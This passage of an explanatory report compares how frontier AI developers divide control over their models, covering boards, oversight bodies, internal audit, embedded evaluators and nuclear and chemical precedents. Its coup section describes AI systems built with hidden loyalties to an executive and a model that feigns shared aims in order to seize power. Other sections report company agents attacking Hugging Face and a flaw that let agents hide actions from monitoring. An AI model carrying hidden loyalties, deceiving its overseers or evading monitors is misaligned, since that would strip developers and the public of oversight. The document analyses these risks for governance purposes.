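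The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent comparison, based on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F. The table combines the experts' governance grades with the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Governance score | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Index grade for governance |
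|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | C− |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | F |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% | – |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | – |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% | – |

Alibaba's cloud business received a D−, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai and the French company Mistral failed along with xAI. Some of the low grades reflect a lack of response to the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it.

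Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so the grades measure the division of control less well than their label implies. Meta, for example, lost marks for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing the company. A company could protect its whistleblowers perfectly and let its chief executive decide alone what to release. Whistleblowing still matters for a body with a veto, which may depend on staff to tell it what managers leave out.

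The fourth indicator records each company's legal structure. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the entry reads simply "for-profit company".

The index also describes a change at Anthropic that the older study does not include. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's risk report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are more dangerous. This gives the trustees a veto of their own in such cases only. The veto depends on the policy, which Anthropic has rewritten before.

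### Google's boards and councils

The founders of DeepMind, a British laboratory, worried about the dangers of powerful AI and wanted outside oversight. When Google bought the company in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, they got Google to promise that an ethics board would oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never announced who sat on the board or what it decided, so outsiders can't apply any of the four tests to it. There is no public sign that the board ever stopped anything.

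DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more legal autonomy. They wanted a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought a single company should not control the kind of AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. It owned DeepMind and paid for its staff and computers, so the founders had little to bargain with. They had more leverage before the sale, when they could have refused to sell, but the ethics board they obtained then depended on Google to set it up and respect it. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the laboratory more closely to Google's products.

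On March 26, 2019, Google also announced an outside council for the whole company, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

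The council could only give advice, so abolishing it did not change who controlled Google's AI. But Google needed nobody's consent to abolish it, and did so nine days after announcing its creation. Google's staff helped to end the council, as OpenAI's staff helped to defeat that company's board in 2023. But Google's staff objected to one of the council's members, and the council had not threatened their jobs or the value of their shares.

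Google's current decision-making bodies are internal. Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Needing the forum's approval could constrain a team that wants to launch a model. But if Google's executives choose the forum's members and can overrule them, the company is only restraining itself when the forum refuses a launch.

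Google's public account of who makes safety decisions became vaguer in 2025. The February version of DeepMind's safety framework named three internal councils that might review its plans for dealing with a dangerous capability. Stelling and colleagues found that the September version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The new version also allowed Google to justify a release partly by how little risk it would add to that already posed by competitors' models. If rivals become less careful, Google can release a more dangerous model without breaking its own rule.

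The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has a new section on governance. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Google may have such a body without describing it, but then rivals, customers and staff have no reason to rely on it.

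### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has accepted more binding decisions from outsiders than any other company discussed here, though the decisions concern social media posts. The company, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board in 2019 after several crises had damaged its reputation. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) describe the board as the largest experiment so far in independent oversight of an online platform.

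The board decides whether Meta was right to remove a particular post or leave it up. Meta must obey unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta must respond publicly but may refuse.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have unusually secure positions. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose other members, but trustees now formally appoint members. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for their decisions. Meta can't amend the board's charter unless both the trustees and the board agree.

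Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes one of the board's rulings. But the trust will eventually run out, and Meta could then get rid of the board by not refilling it.

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. The board reported that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. It was measuring its own usefulness, and it counted partly adopted recommendations the same as fully adopted ones. The figure also doesn't show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway.

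In its best-known case, in 2021, the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but ruled that Facebook could not leave it indefinite. Facebook complied with this politically sensitive decision by setting the suspension at two years.

Meta's Oversight Board has the final say on individual cases, but Meta controls nearly everything that affects its revenue, including its content rules, how its algorithms rank posts, and its advertising business. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the board could ever review, and the board could only criticize them afterward.

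Meta's good record of complying with its Oversight Board's rulings on posts is weak evidence that a company would obey a veto over AI models, because restoring one post barely affects Meta, while holding back a model for a month could make a developer lose its lead. The board also ordinarily has up to 90 days to decide a case about something already online. An AI committee would have to decide before the release, because a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

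Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but they argue that the problem of constraining a powerful company is much the same. They want frontier developers to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, such a body should have:

- funding that the company can't revoke;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
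- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change at its convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law for this. That law gives less guidance on whether a model's hacking ability makes it too dangerous to release, so an AI committee would probably need technical standards as well. If the developer wrote those standards, it could weaken them before a difficult case reached the committee.

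These recommendations address most of the weaknesses that made earlier bodies easy to ignore or dissolve. For instance, Yoshino and Lemos criticize Anthropic's trust because its trustees serve only one-year terms and it publishes so little about its work. They are less specific about which AI decisions should be binding, which would largely determine how much the body could restrict the company. A committee that rules on individual complaints about a chatbot would be useful and easy for a developer to tolerate, but it would leave the developer free to train and release whatever it wanted.

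The Oversight Board has ruled on posts that people made with AI, such as fake explicit images of public figures, but it has no authority over Meta's AI models and can't stop Meta from training or releasing one. Under Meta's April 2026 safety framework, which the Future of Life Institute summarizes, the Chief AI Officer supervises testing and safeguards and also approves releases. In Fama and Jensen's terms, one person holds both decision management and much of decision control. Meta's board of directors oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't specify whether the board can stop a release.

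Even if the directors had that power, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, could replace them, because his super-voting shares give him a majority of the votes. He has also rejected calls for the industry to coordinate on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products and opposes having any public or private body govern AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning a joint standards body.

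Zuckerberg's position has some logic. A company that knows it will take the blame can't use a committee's approval as an excuse, and a joint body might protect large companies from smaller competitors. But a developer bears only part of the harm from an accident, so being responsible for its own systems gives it too little reason to be careful. Zuckerberg also has the final say at Meta, because nobody can outvote him. The Oversight Board shows that he will accept outside decisions on matters that don't threaten his control of the company.

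### xAI and the developers that publish less

Elon Musk's xAI began in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company in Nevada. A month later it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. In May 2024 it quietly amended the charter again to give up that status.

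xAI nevertheless continued to describe itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, it did so when it sued OpenAI in November 2024 and as late as May 2025, before journalists discovered the change. Musk's side was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose during the same period.

The status would not have given anyone a veto over Musk, but its removal after a short time shows how easily even a mild commitment could be dropped. The public learned of the change more than a year later.

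The company's safety framework changed in a similar way. A draft from February 2025 contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities and committed xAI to have outsiders test its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests. Stelling and colleagues note that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits. xAI also dropped the commitment to outside testing and replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with a statement that it "may" do so. xAI may have had technical reasons for dropping the limits, but it didn't explain the changes, and nobody outside its leadership had to agree to them.

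SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. SpaceX now has ultimate authority over xAI's models, and Musk is its chief executive and has long held a majority of its votes. xAI's August 2025 framework was still current when the Future of Life Institute reviewed the company four months after the purchase. The framework makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, but it doesn't specify who approves a release or which body, if any, oversees that decision. It also allows for the possibility that a model's expected benefits will outweigh dangers found in testing.

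In September 2026, Musk endorsed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace of AI development. Musk could slow xAI down considerably, and more quickly than a committee could, but he could also change his mind without asking anyone.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral have published no safety frameworks of their own. The three Chinese companies signed a shared set of commitments, which include designating a leader responsible for AI safety and setting up specialist teams. Z.ai and Alibaba do have safety teams, but these consist of the companies' own staff, and the commitments don't include creating an independent body that could overrule management.

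### Why did some companies divide control and not others?

OpenAI divided control when it was three years old, by putting its for-profit subsidiary under a nonprofit board, and Anthropic did so at two, by creating its trust. At the time, neither had many investors or employees with a lot to lose. Google and Meta had been listed companies for years before they began to compete over today's AI models, so giving someone a new veto would have taken power from people who already had it.

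A young company can set up a veto more easily than an old one, but its founders still have to want one. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all founded in 2023, and none of them has divided control.

The founders' beliefs explain some of the difference. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous and that whoever built it would need some kind of check. Zuckerberg has generally been more optimistic. But fear of AI doesn't always lead a founder to accept a check, because he may believe that he is the person who can best be trusted with it. Musk had warned about AI for years and co-founded OpenAI partly for that reason, yet when he started xAI, he evidently did not conclude that someone should be able to overrule him.

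The effect of needing outside capital is harder to judge. Google and Meta could pay for their AI research from advertising profits, so they had less need to reassure investors, donors or recruits that they would keep their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic had to win over outsiders before they had much revenue, and a visible check on their leaders may have helped, especially with researchers who worried about safety. Yet investors pressed OpenAI to weaken its nonprofit's control, and xAI raised billions of dollars without giving anyone a veto. Needing outside money seems to encourage a company to divide control only if the people it needs care about having control divided.

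Existing voting control is the explanation that best fits the American cases. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a joint majority at Alphabet. Musk controls xAI, now through SpaceX. No outsider is known to have a veto over any of these companies' models. When OpenAI and Anthropic divided control, no single founder at either company had a majority of the votes to give up. Anthropic's founders took their joint majority three years after creating the trust, and they left in place the trust's right to elect most of the directors.

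This pattern among five companies doesn't prove that voting control prevents a founder from sharing power. Founders who dislike being overruled may be more likely to secure a voting majority. The explanations also overlap, because the older companies are the ones with large profits and entrenched founders.

DeepMind was three years old when Google bought it, and its founders held much the same beliefs as the people who later started OpenAI and Anthropic. Over about seven years, they asked Google for an ethics board and then for legal autonomy. But they had sold the company, so the decision was Google's.

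## Who controls the models from day to day?

People inside a frontier developer instruct its models around the clock, but its board of directors meets only a few times a year. A committee that can stop a release may never learn who used an unreleased model without its safeguards or changed whose orders it follows. This gap in oversight matters most if the company's own leaders might use a very capable model to take power.

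### How a few insiders could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this danger should be taken seriously. They are writing about AI that is far more capable than the models of 2025 and can outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each ran as efficiently as a human brain.

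Even a dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to seize and run a country, and they can refuse to cooperate. AI systems could do their work instead, and whoever trains the systems could make them obey one person.

Forethought describes how this might begin inside a company. In its scenario, a leading developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The system will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused or reported.

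A chief executive could order his company's obedient AI systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that, without any human employee knowing. These models would appear to respect the law and serve their users while working for him. Armed forces might eventually buy the models. They would test them carefully first, but a hidden loyalty could be very hard to find, especially if the company's technology was well ahead of the inspectors'.

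Leaders could also keep the best capabilities to themselves, perhaps citing security. They could then develop weapons without staff who might blow the whistle, or hack robots that the state's military had already deployed. They might not need to control much of the military, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

OpenAI's employees forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 because the company couldn't quickly replace them. If models did most of the work, a board would have less to fear from a staff revolt, but refusing to help a chief executive break the law would also be less likely to stop him.

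### Can a company guard against its own leaders?

Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with a coup into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. It also wants models that do AI research to refuse to insert hidden loyalties or get around security. It recommends that several independent groups test whether models follow these rules, and that auditors examine the models, their training data and the code for hidden loyalties.

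The other recommendations limit the leaders more directly. A company's security should keep senior executives, as well as hackers, from getting unauthorized access to models without safeguards. The company should share information about what its models can do and how it uses its computing power. It should also share the capabilities themselves with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone.

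AI this capable may be a long way off, or may never arrive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge broad disagreement about this, but say many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. More recently, a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development has raised concerns about how close companies are to automating that work, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes the timeline more believable, but it isn't evidence that anyone would attempt a coup.

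Rival companies might also protect against domination by any one company's leaders, because no executive has exclusive access if several developers have similar models. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but still considers it serious with several. Competition therefore reduces this risk, but it also pushes companies to release models too early.

A would-be ruler would also need AI that does what he wants, and nobody can yet guarantee that. He probably would not risk using an obviously unreliable model. But a model that only pretended to share his aims might help him take power and later seize that power for itself.

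The most serious objection is that a leader could remove the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought concedes that this is "a real risk" but gives several reasons to adopt the safeguards anyway. A company can't remove government oversight on its own. Its leaders will find the other safeguards harder to drop if they impose little burden and most people accept the reasons for them. And someone who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never consider it.

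Leaders also don't know who will end up with the most powerful AI, so even the most powerful leaders have reason to support protections now. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it gets weaker as one company pulls ahead, because that company's leaders can then guess who will benefit from having no protections.

### Why a veto over releases is not enough

A committee that guards against rushed releases has a fairly well-defined job. The company plans a launch, staff test the model, and the committee considers the results before a known date. An executive can misuse a model inside the company without launching anything, so there is no set date when he must ask for the committee's consent.

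A veto over releases could increase the danger of a coup. The longer a committee holds a model back, the longer only insiders can use it. The remedy is probably to give a few outside parties access before the general public. A committee that worries only about accidents might not think of this, and might see any wider access as an added risk.

To guard against insiders, a company has to divide control over the everyday use of its models. For example, it could require a second person, whom the chief executive can't dismiss, to approve any use of its most capable models without safeguards and any change to whose orders a model follows. Many companies similarly require two signatures on a large payment. The company would also need records of these uses and changes that no executive could delete, and someone outside the chief executive's authority to read them.

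This arrangement would slow a company's work less than a release veto if it covered only the most dangerous uses. But it would be harder to enforce because an improper instruction to an internal model, unlike a public launch, may show up only in the company's records.

### Advisers, officers and staff

Several bodies inside the companies are closer to daily work than their boards are. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

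The group's members work at the company, so they can learn about a problem long before a part-time director does. But they are also company leaders, management can overrule them, and the group exists under a policy that OpenAI writes and can change. At best, the group passes the information test, and it fails the other three. It may still prevent many mistakes, since executives who want to avoid an accident have good reason to listen to experts. But an executive who planned to misuse a model could reject the group's advice or not ask for it.

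Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the final decision on a model. The officer is an employee, so the chief executive could replace an officer who refused to approve a model, unless the board protects the officer's job.

Anthropic also says it has internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from training or deploying its models in harmful ways. These address the right danger, which is possible misuse by the company itself. But outsiders can't apply the four tests to this general assurance without knowing who runs the mechanisms, what those people see, and whether they could stop an order from the chief executive.

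Employees may be the first to notice such an order. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks inside the company. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. This gives the board information that managers might have left out. But quarterly reports could come too late, since one company's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. Because the law requires the channel, it isn't evidence of what companies would do voluntarily. It will also carry fewer warnings if models replace the staff who would have sent them.

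### Auditors who report to the board

An internal auditor can investigate without waiting for a complaint. In 2024, Jonas Schuett, who also worked on the ethics board proposal, was among the first to argue that internal audit could help AI companies manage risks that tests of individual models miss. He warned that audits could slow down releases, that they require rare technical skills, and that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

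*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit function in which a chief audit executive proposes what to examine over the coming months and the board approves the plan. The auditors report their findings directly to the board.

Auditors can examine the company at three levels. At the model level, they check whether tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and whether safeguards work. This provides the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly as models and attack methods change. At the level of the surrounding systems, they check matters such as who can use unreleased models and whether the company keeps adequate records. At the governance level, they check whether committees, release approvals and emergency powers work as the company claims. These audits cost less and stay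 useful for longer.

An auditor trying to catch an executive misusing a model would mostly need to examine the company's systems and governance, because a model can pass every test of its behavior while the wrong person has an unrestricted copy. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks on frontier developers go beyond narrow technical claims to cover the whole organization.

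**What may the auditors see?** Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- structural, such as safety policies and organization charts;
- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls;
- operational, such as interviews with staff and records of incidents;
- technical, such as logs, code and test results.

An auditor who saw only the first two kinds could confirm that a company had good rules, but not that anyone followed them. Technical access gives better evidence but makes leaks more likely. To limit that risk, a company can give different auditors different levels of access, have them work in a secure environment, or restrict how long they have access.

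The choice of auditors affects this too. A company may trust its own employees with more secrets, but outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists.

Checks could take place anywhere from once a year to continuously, with special reviews when something goes wrong. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models were released roughly every 110 days. A company on that schedule would release about three models between annual audits. More frequent checks take more of the staff's time. A sensible compromise might be to review the board's procedures once a year and the use of unrestricted models continuously.

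The effect of the auditor's findings depends on how much power the board has. At Meta, the auditor would report to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. At Anthropic, the trustees elect most of the board that would receive the report, so the findings could matter a great deal if the founders disagreed with the trustees.

Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored don't mention internal audit, but companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to improve. The code requires them to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate, but lets them decide who checks this.

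### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers mostly worked remotely, not inside the company as embedded evaluators do. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it accessed the model online. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

OpenAI tried a closer arrangement from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system.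 OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Outsiders also investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they had too little time and too few people to make full use of their access to OpenAI. The three investigators spent only six days there, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

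In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. If Anthropic keeps its pledge, its evaluators will do well on the information test. But this access won't divide control unless the evaluators also have secure positions and the power to refuse something.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would conduct the assessments. The table shows what each agreed to examine and what it may see and publish.

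| Assessor | Question | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training data and results, and approved staff | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behavior, and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
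| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended? | A few models, selected tests and results, and safety documents | A report on released models only, after possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Internal models and systems | What it learns as the work progresses |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. But OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehavior METR proposed in October.

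Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from them for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unflattering.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It doesn't pay Transluce for the assessment but covers computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the access is not "employee-like".

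Goodfire is the least like an outside inspector, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

### The limits on access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. WXPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would give an employee who wanted to report an executive good reason to keep quiet. Apollo can't include even what approved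 staff tell it in its reports unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Employees also have reason for caution because OpenAI recently fired three safety staff who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the firings could discourage others whether or not OpenAI was right about the three. All three former employees regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, which one of them, Tomek Korbak, called "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

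OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and the company has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Developers also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That is a fair reason to screen people and protect some data, but a weaker reason to let the company choose which employees an assessor may meet, since the assessors have already agreed to protect confidential information.

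The arrangements do poorly on the four tests. OpenAI chose the organizations and controls which people and information they can reach. The terms let the assessors examine and report, but not stop a training run, an internal use or a release. The pilots are short, and OpenAI can decline to arrange another.

The agreements are only partly voluntary. Mowshowitz writes that nobody forced OpenAI to make its pledge, but the company made it after the Hugging Face attack and now links the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The agreements are the kind of step a company takes after a scandal and under threat, with some negotiation.

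The four assessments also do little to guard against a coup. Apollo will look for models that work against their developers' intentions, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what one developer intended. Apollo's methods might reveal such a loyalty, but it hasn't agreed to look for one. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An inspector would be most likely to find an executive bypassing the rules by checking those practices.

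### What seeing can achieve

Evaluators can improve safety without blocking anything. The July pilot found weaknesses that OpenAI says it then fixed, presumably because its managers wanted to be able to see what their agents were doing. This works whenever the company and the evaluator want the same thing. They probably do for most failures, since companies don't usually want their models to misbehave.

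When an evaluator's interests diverge from the company's, the evaluator's main power is to say publicly what the company refused. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its findings. OpenAI can still refuse requests, but customers, legislators and rivals will be able to see that it did. The July evaluators did not have the same freedom to report such limits.

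Evaluators who worked at several developers could also confirm to rivals that each company was keeping its promises, without revealing its secrets. They would need similar access at each company, but OpenAI has given each of its four assessors different terms.

Evaluators could also inform OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which does have a veto. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings, including results it can't publish about internal models, and can take disputes about access directly to it. Until now the committee has depended largely on what OpenAI's managers and staff chose to tell it. If Transluce finds that the company's tests miss dangerous behavior, the committee can demand better ones and halt releases until it gets them.

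## When have whole industries accepted oversight before a law required it?

OpenAI chose its own embedded evaluators, and their agreements don't bind its rivals. In some older industries, companies jointly accepted the same inspectors or code of conduct, which made it less likely that a careful company would fall behind. American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each did this after a disaster, though no law required it. Most large American companies, across industries, also had boards made up mostly of independent directors by the time the rules required them.

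### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, recommended stricter regulation and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. No one had ordered them to do this, though they faced the threat of stricter regulation after the accident.

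*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) is the first in-depth account of how nuclear safety changed after the Three Mile Island accident. Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. The companies learned from it that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

They also shared a financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act limits what a nuclear operator must pay for an accident, but if the accident is costly enough, the operators of other reactors can be charged an extra premium. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks the companies created INPO because they suddenly understood it.

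A team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant about every two years. Some are permanent INPO staff, some are on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and others work at another company's plant and join for a single inspection. They study the plant's records, then spend about two weeks on site. They also watch how operators handle emergencies in a simulator.

The inspectors compare the plant with standards of excellence that INPO and the industry write together, which go beyond legal requirements. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance that substantially reduces the margin of safety.

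INPO shares its grades with all the member companies but not with the public. By about 2010, its president was meeting privately once a year with the companies' chief executives and telling them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At dinner, in front of everyone, INPO congratulated only the plants that had received a 1.

Poor grades can also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, can see INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for plants with the best ones. It requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems, which would make it harder for that company to get insurance, but as of 2007 it had never needed to.

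The NRC is a more powerful threat because it can shut down a plant. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where they had found employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters but was still dissatisfied. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When its owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a plan to restart it, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO sharply criticized the proposal, and several top executives lost their jobs.

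INPO does well on the information test, but its independence is limited. In 2007, its 14 directors were 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays for them. Still, no single chief executive can dismiss an inspector who criticizes his plant or close INPO to avoid a bad grade, though all the chief executives together could weaken it. INPO therefore divides control within a company much better than between the industry and the public.

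INPO's report describes large improvements in plant performance and safety. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated at full power, and it had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

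It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving researchers no similar group of non-members for comparison. The NRC was also regulating the plants, and the operators were gaining experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the companies' own teams most of the credit. In 2026, the NRC placed no reactor in the three worst of its five performance categories, but that doesn't show how much was due to the NRC and how much to INPO.

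INPO also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. INPO attributed this partly to a poor safety culture, which its inspections are meant to find. It then had every American plant examine itself for similar problems.

Nuclear operators barely competed with one another when they founded INPO. Most sold electricity in their own territory at regulated prices, so a company in Pennsylvania couldn't win customers from one in Georgia by ignoring an inspector. Caution was also often profitable, since a well-maintained plant breaks down less and sells more electricity.

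By 2007, deregulation had made some of the companies compete. INPO reported that they still shared safety information but kept data about costs and power sales private. Peer inspection can evidently survive some competition once it exists. It is less clear whether the companies would have accepted it in 1979 if they had been competing for the same customers.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

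In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and required all its members to take part.

Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of people with a favorable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

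Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide how much to reduce it and how. It might redesign a factory or just use less paper in its offices. The company then assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check.

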